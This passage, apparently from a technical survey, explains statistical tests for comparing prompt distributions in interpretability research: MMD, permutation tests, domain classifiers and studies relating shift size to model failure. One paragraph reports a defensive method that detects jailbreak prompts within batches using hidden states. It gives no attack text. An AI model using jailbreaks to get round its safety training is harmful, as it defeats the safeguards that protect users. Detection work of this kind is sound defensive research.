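The median distance can be a poor choice of bandwidth when prompts fall into clusters. Suppose each environment mixes many topics whose activations lie about 100 apart, and the cue moves an activation by 1. Most pairs of prompts come from different topics, so the median distance is about 100. At that bandwidth, two activations that differ only in the cue have a similarity of 0.99995, so the cue barely affects MMD. Measuring MMD separately within each topic avoids this problem.

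### The permutation test

To find out whether an estimate is larger than sampling error would produce, we can compare it with estimates from shuffled data:

1. Compute $\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2$ from the two sets of prompts.
2. Pool the prompts, shuffle their environment labels, and divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute $\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2$ for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
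5. Divide one plus the number of shuffled values at least as large as the original by one plus the number of shuffles.

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. Shuffling the labels does not change the similarities between prompts, so we only have to compute them once.

The test works because the labels are arbitrary when both sets come from the same distribution. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the pooled sample is then exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, so the shuffled statistic has the same distribution as the original. A test at the 5% level therefore gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however small the sample. The median bandwidth keeps this guarantee because shuffling does not change the median of the pooled distances.

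Exchangeability fails if the prompts are not independent. Suppose each environment has three templates, each filled with 200 combinations of names. Shuffling individual prompts treats these as 600 independent observations per environment, so the test will almost certainly reject, even if we assigned the six templates to the environments at random. We should shuffle whole templates instead. But there are only 20 ways to assign six templates to two environments with three in each, and swapping the environments gives the same MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and no shift could be significant at the 5% level. With five templates in each environment, the smallest p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

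*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports a mild form of this problem in experiments that use language models as survey respondents. With five perturbations of each prompt, a permutation test on small samples rejected slightly less often than intended, because it could produce only a few different p-values. The effect disappears as the number of perturbations grows.

The power of the test is also easy to simulate when prompts come from a generator. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) describes drawing two fresh samples, running the full permutation test on them, and repeating. The share of repetitions with a p-value below the chosen level estimates the test's power to detect that the environments differ, which is separate from the invariance test's power to reject a rival explanation.

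Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. For example, a benchmark might be a fixed set of 10,000 prompts drawn from a generator that almost never produces the same prompt twice. A sample of 100 prompts drawn with replacement from the benchmark will more likely than not contain no repeats. Without repeats, it looks exactly like a fresh sample from the generator, even though the two distributions barely overlap.

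### Why high dimension costs power

Gretton and colleagues tested MMD on normal distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions and reported that it performed well. They also tested it on gene measurements, with 25 tissue samples from each group and 12,600 measurements per sample. It failed to detect the difference between healthy and tumour tissue in only 1% of repetitions.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, dispute the belief that kernel tests cope well with high dimension. They argue that estimating MMD accurately is a different problem from deciding whether it is 0. They also show that power falls polynomially with dimension in a fair comparison, meaning one where adding dimensions does not make the shift easier to detect. One of Gretton and colleagues' experiments changed the variance in every dimension,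 so each new dimension added evidence. Tumours probably also alter many genes at once. A cue in a prompt, however, may affect only a few directions among hundreds.

The calculation from the previous section shows how much the number of dimensions affects the power of an MMD test. It assumes 100 prompts from each environment, activations with independent dimensions of variance 1, and a cue that shifts one dimension by one standard deviation. In 768 dimensions, any two activations are about 39 apart, so the median bandwidth is about 39. With a bandwidth this large, the squared MMD is nearly proportional to the squared distance between the means, and it picks up noise from all 768 dimensions. At the 5% level, the test has more than 99% power in ten dimensions, but only about 35% in 768 and 14% in 4,096.

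One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before testing. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reduces embeddings of digit images from 84 dimensions to 64 before applying MMD. At 64 dimensions, the power in our example would be about 96% if the reduction kept the whole shift.

Reducing dimensions with PCA, for example, may discard the difference between two prompt sets. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction can hide a shift, but they suspect that this is very rare unless someone designs the shift to evade detection. That is less reassuring for invariance tests, because a rival explanation may rely on a cue that accounts for very little of the variance. When we know the cue, it is better to project onto its subspace, estimated from separate prompts.

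A reduction can also use the task's classes. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) take a trained image classifier and multiply each activation in a layer by the weights that carry it to the next layer. They average these products over the training images of each class, then represent a new image by the distances between its own products and the class averages. With ten classes, this reduces a layer with thousands of connections to ten numbers. They report that tests on these numbers detected shifts better than tests on the classifier's outputs. For indirect objects, the classes could be "first-named person gives" and "second-named person gives".

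We can also test the dimensions one at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single variable by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With $K$ dimensions, the Bonferroni correction counts the result as significant only if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/K$, which is 0.000065 for 768 dimensions. A shift of one standard deviation in a single dimension usually gives a p-value of about one in a million with 100 prompts per environment, well below this threshold. But if the same shift is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, each moves by only 0.036 standard deviations, and no single test is likely to detect it.

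The researcher can instead learn the kernel from the data, by training a small network on half of the prompts to produce features for which MMD is large relative to its sampling noise. The permutation test then runs on the other half with the network fixed. In image experiments at the 5% level, *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 4.6% and 4.8% for a deep-kernel version of MMD, and 3.7% to 5.2% for two tests based on classifiers. Learning the features therefore need not inflate the false-alarm rate, but it leaves fewer prompts for the test.

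### Training a domain classifier

A domain classifier also learns its features from the data, and its result is easier to read. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label the prompts from one environment 0 and an equal number from the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
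4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the environments have the same distribution, the labels are unpredictable, and the accuracy on $n$ test prompts is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$.

The best possible accuracy depends only on the total variation distance. Let $E$ be the set of prompts that a classifier assigns to the second environment, $Q$. It is right about a prompt from $Q$ with probability $Q(E)$ and about a prompt from the first environment, $P$, with probability $1-P(E)$. Since each environment supplies half of the prompts,

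$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(1-P(E)\big)+\tfrac12 Q(E)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(E)-P(E)\big)$$

The largest possible value of $Q(E)-P(E)$ is the total variation distance, so

$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+TV(P,Q)}{2}$$

To reach it, the classifier must choose $Q$ whenever a prompt is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$. A classifier that outputs accurate probabilities does this automatically. As *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out, the ratio of the two likelihoods equals the classifier's odds times a known constant, which is 1 when the samples are the same size.

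Research on domain adaptation, which studies how to carry a model over to new data, often reports the proxy A-distance instead:

$$d_A=2\,(1-2\times\text{error})$$

The A-distance is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it separates the two sets of prompts perfectly. The best possible classifier has error $(1-TV)/2$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, so its A-distance is $2\,TV$. The A-distance is computed from the classifier's accuracy alone and adds no information to it.

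A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance. If its expected accuracy is 60%, the distance is at least 0.2. At 50%, the bound is zero, so the distance could be any size.

Sets A and C illustrate this if each contains both name orders. Suppose we give a classifier two facts about each prompt, namely who comes first and who gives. In A, they are always different people, and in C they are always the same person. The total variation distance is therefore 1. But Mary comes first in half of the prompts in each set, and she gives in half of the prompts in each set. If the four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression on the two facts assigns both a weight of 0, and its accuracy is 50%. A network with one hidden layer can learn the combination and reach 100%. (MMD can also be insensitive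 to a change in how features are correlated.)

A more flexible classifier finds more of these differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer prompts for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between higher accuracy and a larger test set, both of which increase power. We can choose among several classifiers by cross-validation, as long as we use only the training set.

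### A small shift and a large one

For two normal distributions with variance 1, we can compare all these measures exactly. The best classifier puts its threshold halfway between the means, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the means and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Difference in means | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | Total variation distance | Best accuracy | A-distance | Test prompts for 80% power |
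|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 0.08 | about 3,900 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.38 | 69.1% | 0.77 | about 40 |

The squared MMD is 92 times larger in the second row, while the total variation distance is only 9.6 times larger. Most of this gap comes from squaring, because the MMD itself rises from 0.044 to 0.42, also a factor of 9.6. Comparing squared values therefore exaggerates the differences between shifts.

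The last column comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation for the power of a classifier that exceeds chance by $\epsilon$ on $n$ test prompts:

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, here 5%. Training the classifier takes further prompts.

A very different shift can produce almost the same numbers as the first row. Suppose that 90% of the second environment is identical to the first, and in the other 10% the activation is higher by 1 on average. Diluting a shift this way multiplies the total variation distance by 0.1 and the squared MMD by 0.01, which gives a squared MMD of 0.0018 and a best accuracy of 51.9%. Neither measure distinguishes a small change in every prompt from a large change in a tenth of them, but the frequency of the most unusual prompts does.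 An activation of 3 is 2.1 times as common in the diluted environment as in the original, but only 1.3 times as common when every prompt shifts by 0.1.

### A small p-value is not a large shift

Suppose the classifier for the small shift gets exactly 52% of its test prompts right. With 200 test prompts, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{200})$, or 3.5 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 0.57 standard deviations above chance, and the one-sided p-value is 0.29. With 10,000 test prompts, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so the same 52% is four standard deviations above chance and the p-value is 0.00003.

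The two cases compare the same environments and differ only in the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, the test has only 14% power to detect a shift of this size, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the environments match. The significant result shows that they differ, but their total variation distance is only 0.04, so even a badly wrong explanation may pass the invariance test.

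Rabanser and colleagues detected a real shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two sets are supposed to be random samples from one source. Many of the test images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes, and a separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and the test sixes are a little more open. Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless to the accuracy of a digit classifier.

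A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value. If a classifier labels 52% of 10,000 test prompts correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 51.0% to 53.0%. The lower end implies a total variation distance of at least 0.02. The upper end does not limit the distance, because another classifier might do better. With the same accuracy on only 200 test prompts, the interval runs from 45% to 59%, which shows that the experiment was too small to tell whether the two sets differ.

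### When one phrase gives perfect accuracy

A high accuracy can be just as misleading. If every prompt in the second environment and none in the first begins with "Please complete this sentence", a classifier needs only that phrase to reach 100%. This result is correct, because the total variation distance between whole prompts is 1. But if the name order is the same in both environments, adding the phrase doesn't make a test of "copy the first name" any more informative. The accuracy would also stay at 100% if we reversed the name order in every prompt in the second environment.

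When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared photographs with images from generative networks, all their tests on the raw pixels separated the two almost perfectly, whether the generated images looked good or bad, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. Replacing the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs made the tests useful for ranking the generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest limiting the classifier's weights or comparing how quickly it learns, to distinguish between cases where its accuracy is close to perfect.

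With prompts, we can control the classifier's input. Suppose every prompt in the first environment mentions a store and has 13 words, and the second-named person is the giver in 90% of them. Every prompt in the second environment mentions a park, half have an extra four-word phrase, and the second-named person is the giver in 60%.

| What the classifier sees | Total variation distance | Best accuracy | A-distance |
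|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Only the number of words | 0.5 | 75% | 1 |
| Only whether the first- or second-named person gives | 0.3 | 65% | 0.6 |

Only the last row is relevant to "copy the first name". We can measure it directly because we know the cue. When we don't know the cue, the usual approach is to remove the obvious differences one by one and retrain the classifier after each step.

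Stripping the templates means deleting fixed phrases and replacing places, objects and names with placeholders, with the names numbered as before. If the classifier's accuracy then drops from 100% to about 50%, nearly everything it had found was in the template wording. If the accuracy stays well above 50%, the two sets of prompts also differ in some other way.

We can train one classifier on length alone to see how much of the difference between environments it explains, then **match the lengths** by selecting prompts so that both environments have the same distribution of lengths. In the example, this means dropping the 17-word prompts. But matching can also change the cue. If the extra phrase occurs in every prompt where the first-named person gives, dropping the long prompts removes all of those from the second environment. The first-named person then gives in 10% of prompts in the first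 environment and none in the second, so the difference in the cue shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and changes direction. We should therefore measure the cue again after matching.

The training and test sets should not share templates, because the classifier can memorise which environment each template belongs to. Suppose we take ten templates from one source and assign them to two environments at random. With a random split of the prompts, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even though the environments don't differ systematically. If we hold out whole templates instead, the accuracy should average about 50% over repeated assignments. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of held-out templates than to the number of prompts, so the variance of $1/(4n)$ is far too small if $n$ counts prompts.

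**We can inspect what the classifier uses.** For a simple classifier, we can read the features with the largest weights. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained one to separate machine-learning papers by subject and found that the word stems "infer", "markov" and "carlo" marked papers on Bayesian inference. For any classifier, we can read the prompts it assigns to one environment most confidently, as Rabanser and colleagues did with the sixes. We can also change only the giver in a prompt and see whether the classifier's output changes. If it does not, we can learn nothing about that cue from the accuracy.

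MMD allows a similar check. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which is a prompt's average similarity to the first environment minus its average similarity to the second. It shows where the environments differ. Sorting the prompts by it puts the most typical examples of each environment at opposite ends of the list.

### How the detectors compare

Rabanser and colleagues ran an early large comparison of these methods, on images rather than text. They altered two image collections in ways such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class, then measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The table gives the average detection rate over all the simulated shifts.

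| Representation and test | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a digit or object classifier, one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per pixel value | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

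An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Even with random weights, it can reduce thousands of pixel values to 32 numbers with little compute. That reduction raised the detection rate of MMD from 28% to 43% at 100 samples but only from 55% to 61% at 1,000. At 100 samples the domain classifier did worst, probably because it had so few examples to learn from, but it had largely caught up by 1,000.

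These rates average over shifts of different sizes. With the best method and 100 samples, the rate was 82% for large shifts and 14% for small ones. It was 64% when the change affected every image and 25% when it affected a tenth of them. A test on a small sample can therefore easily miss a cue that appears in only a small fraction of the prompts. The ranking of the methods may not hold for prompts, because noise and rotation affect many pixels, while a cue may change only one word.

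Classifier tests have done better than MMD on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from five pairs of machine-learning subjects, with 138 to 394 test papers per comparison. At the 1% significance level, a small neural network detected the difference in all 500 trials for each pair, while the standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100%. When both samples came from the same subject, the network gave false alarms in 0.2% of trials and MMD in 2.2%, more than twice the intended rate. The task was easy, though, because different subjects use different vocabulary.

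In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) tested several methods on embeddings from a multilingual sentence encoder. Their own test pools the two samples and counts how many points in one of them, the reference, have a nearest neighbour from that same sample. With 250 points in each sample and no shift, the expected count is about 125. A larger count suggests a shift.

Zakharov and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-4, and most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Their results on false alarms are more relevant here. When they calculated p-values from a large-sample formula, the false-alarm rate of their test could depart from the nominal 5% on real text. Shuffling the labels instead brought the rate close to 5% and kept the power high. They suggest that such formulas are inaccurate for hidden states because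 of dependence between observations, high dimension and anisotropy. This is a good reason to prefer permutation tests for prompts, shuffling the labels of whole templates.

The test with the most power depended on the type of shift. On simulated normal data with up to 2,500 dimensions, MMD and a classical test of means did best when the means differed. The nearest-neighbour test did best when the variances differed, with MMD close behind. A researcher who does not know what kind of shift to expect could run MMD and the nearest-neighbour test, and correct for running two tests.

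Zakharov and colleagues also tried to detect responses with unsupported claims by comparing the hidden states of the tokens in the prompt with those in the response. They used two seven-billion-parameter models and three datasets. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD and from 0.54 to 0.78 for their own test. The difference between the two sets of hidden states was therefore only a modest guide to whether a response contained unsupported claims.

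*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a similar idea to whole batches of prompts, to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) mixed in with many more harmless requests. The test compares the model's hidden states on a batch with those on an attack-free sample, and returns the features that separate the two. On a set of jailbreaks for a Llama 3 model, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features fell into two nearly perpendicular groups, one for jailbreaks that wrap the request in an elaborate scenario and one for those that ask directly. A single distance for the whole batch would not have distinguished these groups, even though an explanation of the model's refusals could hold for one and fail for the other.

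## Studies of natural shifts and whether distance predicts failure

A measured distance between two prompt sets would be most useful if larger distances reliably went with more failures. Several studies have checked this on text that differs naturally, such as in author, date, or topic. They measure model performance, not whether an explanation holds, but they show how much a distance can predict.

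### Prompts from different months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum sorted 479,000 English conversations from WildChat by time, user group and place. They divided April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months. They put users into eight groups based on when each user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, and picked nine places, including Tokyo and California. They then built 192 pairs, each with a training set and a test set from a different month, group or place.

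They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 models. For every pair, the shifted model and a reference model trained on better-matched data answered the same 100 test prompts. GPT-4o then picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the shifted model lost.

| Comparison | Pairs | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost | Won | Lost, ignoring ties |
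|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | 0.499 | – | – | – |
| User groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.468 | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Months | 64 | 0.54 | 0.440 | 44% | 37% | 54% |
| Places | 72 | 0.05 | 0.372 | 88% | 1% | 99% |

MAUVE is 1 when there is no shift. The Δ-score is the probability that a random prompt from the second set is more typical of the first set than a random prompt from the first set, so 0.5 means no shift. Pairs of user groups are the closest of the three kinds of natural pair by both measures, but their loss rate is almost as high as that for pairs of places.

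A loss rate, like a distance, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two equally good models with a tie rate of 16%, as observed in the comparisons over time, would each lose on about 42% of prompts. The observed loss rate of 44% is therefore a small disadvantage, which the last column shows more clearly. The 72 random pairs provide a baseline only for distance. Comparing models trained on two random samples would have provided one for loss.

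The rows are also hard to compare because the reference models differ. For a test on a user group or place, the reference model trained only on prompts from that group or place. For a test on month 5, it trained on months 0 to 5, while the shifted model might have trained on months 0 to 2. Half of the reference model's prompts then came from the same months as the shifted model's, and only a sixth came from month 5. The overlap also averages half across all possible pairs of months. Two models with such similar training can't differ much, so the study does not establish that a change of users does more harm than the passage of time.

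Even so, MAUVE would have predicted the loss poorly in particular cases. Prompts from Tokyo and California have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for pairs of months, but the models trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on the Californian ones.

Something other than distance probably contributed to the near-total losses across user groups. One possible factor is the template leakage described earlier. Frequent users often sent variations of one template, which remain after exact duplicates are removed, so a reference model may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Differences in the responses may also have contributed. The models learned from both prompts and responses, and the responses came from several OpenAI models, which different groups may have used in different proportions. None of the distances includes the responses.

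For shifts over time, distance and loss rose together when Seegmiller and Preum averaged the pairs by the number of months between training and testing. The individual pairs are too noisy to support a further conclusion. With 100 prompts and a true loss rate of 44%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each base model's loss rate varied by about that much across the 64 pairs. For shifts between places, the average MAUVE is close to 0 and only 1% of comparisons were wins. Both measurements are so near the end of their range that they vary little, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

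The distances also depend on the model that provides the embeddings, here the tested model itself. For the shift over time, the Δ-score was 0.496 for the Llama model, barely below the random baseline, and 0.418 and 0.405 for the two Qwen models. By MAUVE, however, the Llama model had the largest shift, though only slightly. The loss rates were nearly the same for all three models, at 44% to 45%. The gap between losses and wins widened as the Δ-score fell, from 4.0 percentage points for Llama to 8.6 and 9.4 for the Qwen models. Three models are too few to conclude that the Δ-score is the better predictor, but they show that whether distance appears to predict failure can depend on how both are measured.

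### Earlier correlation studies

In 2020, Kashyap and colleagues compared how well 12 distance measures predicted drops in performance across 130 scenarios. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on one dataset, tested it on others, and correlated the drop with the distance between the datasets. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names, and classifying sentiment.

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
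|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Cosine distance was nearly useless on two of the tasks, despite its popularity. Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed from word frequencies, did about as well as measures based on DistilBERT's activations. Changing the kernel more than doubled the correlation for MMD on names.

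A straight-line fit using even the best measure for parts of speech, with a correlation of 0.48, would leave about three quarters of the variance in the drop unexplained. The higher correlations for sentiment come from only five product categories. These form 20 ordered pairs, but each category occurs in eight of them, so one unusual category could change the correlation considerably.

Kashyap and colleagues also questioned whether their datasets were distinct environments. They used the silhouette score, which is positive if texts are closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one, and negative if they are closer to the other one. The scores ranged from −0.28 to 0.02, so many texts fit a neighbouring dataset at least as well as their own. They recommend defining domains by clustering the texts. Likewise, two prompt sets in an invariance test may be mostly the same environment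 even if they have different names or sources.

### Drops that come from harder data

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, objected to the usual definition of a drop. Suppose a model scores 90 on the domain it trained on, the source, and 75 on a new domain, the target. The drop of 15 looks like a failure to generalise. But if a model trained on the target would itself score only 70 there, the target is simply harder, and the transferred model did better than expected. They therefore measure two drops:

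$$\text{source drop}=SS-ST,\qquad \text{target drop}=TT-ST$$

$SS$ is a model's score after training and testing on the source, $TT$ is the score after training and testing on the target, and $ST$ is the score after training on the source and testing on the target. The source drop equals the target drop plus $SS-TT$, the difference in difficulty. In the example, the source drop is 15, the target drop is −5 and the difference in difficulty is 20.

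Similarly, a model can fail on the target even if its score doesn't fall. Suppose a model scores 70 on a hard source and 85 on an easy target, where a matched model would score 90. The model's score rises by 15 points from source to target, but the target drop is 5 points. Seegmiller and Preum's loss rate is closer to a target drop, because both models answer the same prompts. Rai and colleagues' comparison of a transferred circuit with one found on the second prompt variant is also closer to a target drop.

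Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven tasks, across more than 14,000 domain shifts. The table shows the average rank correlations between these drops and Jensen-Shannon divergence for the models they fine-tuned.

| Task | Average divergence | Average drop | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
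| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 0.27 | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.32 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Question generation | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Title generation | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The correlation between divergence and the source drop is below 0.1 for five of the seven tasks. Divergence is also a poor predictor of how drops differ between tasks. It is slightly larger for question answering than for aspect sentiment, but the average drop is 0.6 points for question answering and 23.0 points for aspect sentiment. This is likely because finding the aspects of a laptop or a restaurant depends on vocabulary that changes with the domain, while the answer to a question is usually in the accompanying text.

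The study also tested large language models that were given four worked examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned. The examples came from a different domain than the test question. These correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.26. They are weak evidence either way, because each task in this experiment had only three domains, which gives six ordered pairs per model.

Difficulty strongly affected the source drop. For the fine-tuned models, the two had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.98, depending on the task. Part of this is arithmetic, because the source drop includes the difference in difficulty. If that difference and the target drop were independent and varied equally, the correlation would already be 0.71. The standard deviations are better evidence. For question generation, the standard deviation was 2.29 for the source drop and only 0.46 for the target drop, so nearly all the variation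 in the source drop came from difficulty.

This also helps to explain why divergence predicted the target drop better. The divergence between books and games is the same in both directions, but the difference in difficulty changes sign. Divergence and the difference in difficulty are therefore uncorrelated when a study includes every pair in both directions, so difficulty only adds noise to the source drop.

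A study that runs in one direction lacks this protection. Suppose a model scores 90 on its own domain, and we test it on three others at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Matched models would score 88, 80 and 70 on those domains, and the transferred model scores one point less on each. The source drops are 3, 11 and 21, rising almost in a straight line with distance, even though the target drop is always 1. Tests of explanations usually run in one direction, from simple prompts to complicated ones, so they are prone to this error.

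### New inputs and changed relations

A single distance can also fail to predict performance because it combines two kinds of change. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate diversity shift, in which one environment has features that the other lacks, from correlation shift, in which both have the same features but relate them differently to the label. They consider only features $z$ that do not cause the label $y$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions in the two environments, $\mathcal{S}$ the features that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

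$$D_{div}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{cor}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment.

In the prompts about Mary and John, we treat the model's answer as the label. Sets A and B each use a place that never occurs in the other, so for the place the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. Now suppose each person comes first in half of the prompts in both A and C. The first name is always the answer in A and never in C, so for the first name the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 1. In the earlier example, where the first name is the answer in 90% of one environment's prompts and 60% of the other's, the correlation shift is 0.3, the same as the total variation distance.

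A rival explanation that relies on a cue predicts well only while the cue and the answer go together. Correlation shift in that cue breaks the link directly. Diversity shift can also expose a rival if it removes something the rival depends on, as replacing "store" does for the landmark rule. Diversity shift in any other feature makes the environments look different without making the rival's predictions worse.

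To estimate the two shifts, Ye and colleagues train a domain classifier that receives the label as well as the input, so that it can learn features whose relation to the label changes. They then estimate how often the learned features occur in each environment, and use this to separate features that occur in both environments from those that occur in only one.

They checked the method on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits coloured red or green. A setting controls how strongly colour correlates with the label. They set it to 0.1 in the training environment and varied it in the test environment. In the last row, they kept it at 0.1 and added blue to the test images. Earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

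| Test environment | Earth mover's distance | MMD | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 (no shift) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, with blue added | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

MMD was 1.00 for the new colour and 0.01 when the link between colour and label reversed. In the second case, digits that had mostly been red were now mostly green, and vice versa. But each colour and each digit remained as common as before, and MMD on these images was insensitive to the new combinations. Sets A and C cause the same problem when both contain each name order. A researcher who selected environments by MMD would have kept the new colour and discarded the pair that exposes a model relying on colour.

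The correlation shifts in the table are plausible. If the setting is the share of images whose colour matches their label, with two labels and two equally common colours, the definition gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the first two rows. The estimates, 0.67 and 0.48, are somewhat low but in about the right ratio.

Ye and colleagues also compared ordinary training with 15 methods meant to improve generalisation. None beat ordinary training overall on both the datasets dominated by diversity shift and those dominated by correlation shift. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of either shift does not indicate how hard it is to generalise. All their datasets contain images, so the numbers do not carry over to text, but the definitions of the two shifts apply to any feature a researcher can label.

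OoD-Bench+, an expanded version published in a journal in March 2026, keeps the distinction between the two kinds of shift. *NICO++*, another image benchmark, likewise measures changes in the inputs separately from changes in their relation to the label. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to tables of numbers but tested only diversity shift. They searched each dataset for a connected region where a simple model failed, removed that region, trained on the rest and tested on the removed region.

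Their results show that the same shift can affect two models very differently. They compared a model built from smooth curves with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and scored both by $R^2$, the share of variance predicted. (A negative value is worse than always predicting the average.) On a dataset of treasury figures, the smooth model fell from 0.995 to 0.904 and LightGBM from 0.992 to −0.275. On a weather dataset, the smooth model fell further, from 0.924 to 0.111, while LightGBM fell from 0.933 to 0.748. A distance computed from the data alone could not have predicted these differences, because it would be the same for both models. The same limit applies to an explanation and its rival, which can respond differently to the same change in the prompts.

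Predicting performance under shift remains an open problem more generally. Yu (2025) describes the limits of prediction methods as not yet well determined, and *ODP-Bench* provides 1,444 trained models for comparing those methods.

### Test prompts and real use

Researchers find most explanations on prompts written for a test, but they usually care about what the model does for its users. The shift from test prompts to real ones is therefore one of the most important to measure. We could train a domain classifier to distinguish test prompts from a sample of real ones. If it reached 90% accuracy, the total variation distance would be at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.8, a circuit that agreed with the model on 95% of test prompts could agree with it on as few as 15% of real ones, because the two scores can differ by at most the distance. The true distance might be larger, so agreement could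 be even lower.

The result would depend on which real prompts we chose, because real use spans many environments. In WildChat, MAUVE averages only 0.05 between places, so a test set that resembles the prompts from Paris may be very different from those from Moscow. WildChat is also a selective sample, because its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept only the first message of each conversation, so an explanation that held on all of these prompts might still fail on the tenth message of a long exchange.

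Their reading of 90 pairs of prompts suggests which cues would distinguish real prompts from test prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. Frequent users repeated templates, probably because they had built the model into a routine, and occasional users asked about a wider range of topics. A researcher's templates may therefore resemble the prompts of frequent users more than those of occasional ones. Each pair matched one of the training prompts most typical of the training set with one of the test prompts least typical of it, so these descriptions exaggerate the typical difference, but they are a good source of candidate cues. If test prompts never contain formatting instructions, for example, the tests can't rule out a rival explanation that fails only when such instructions are present.

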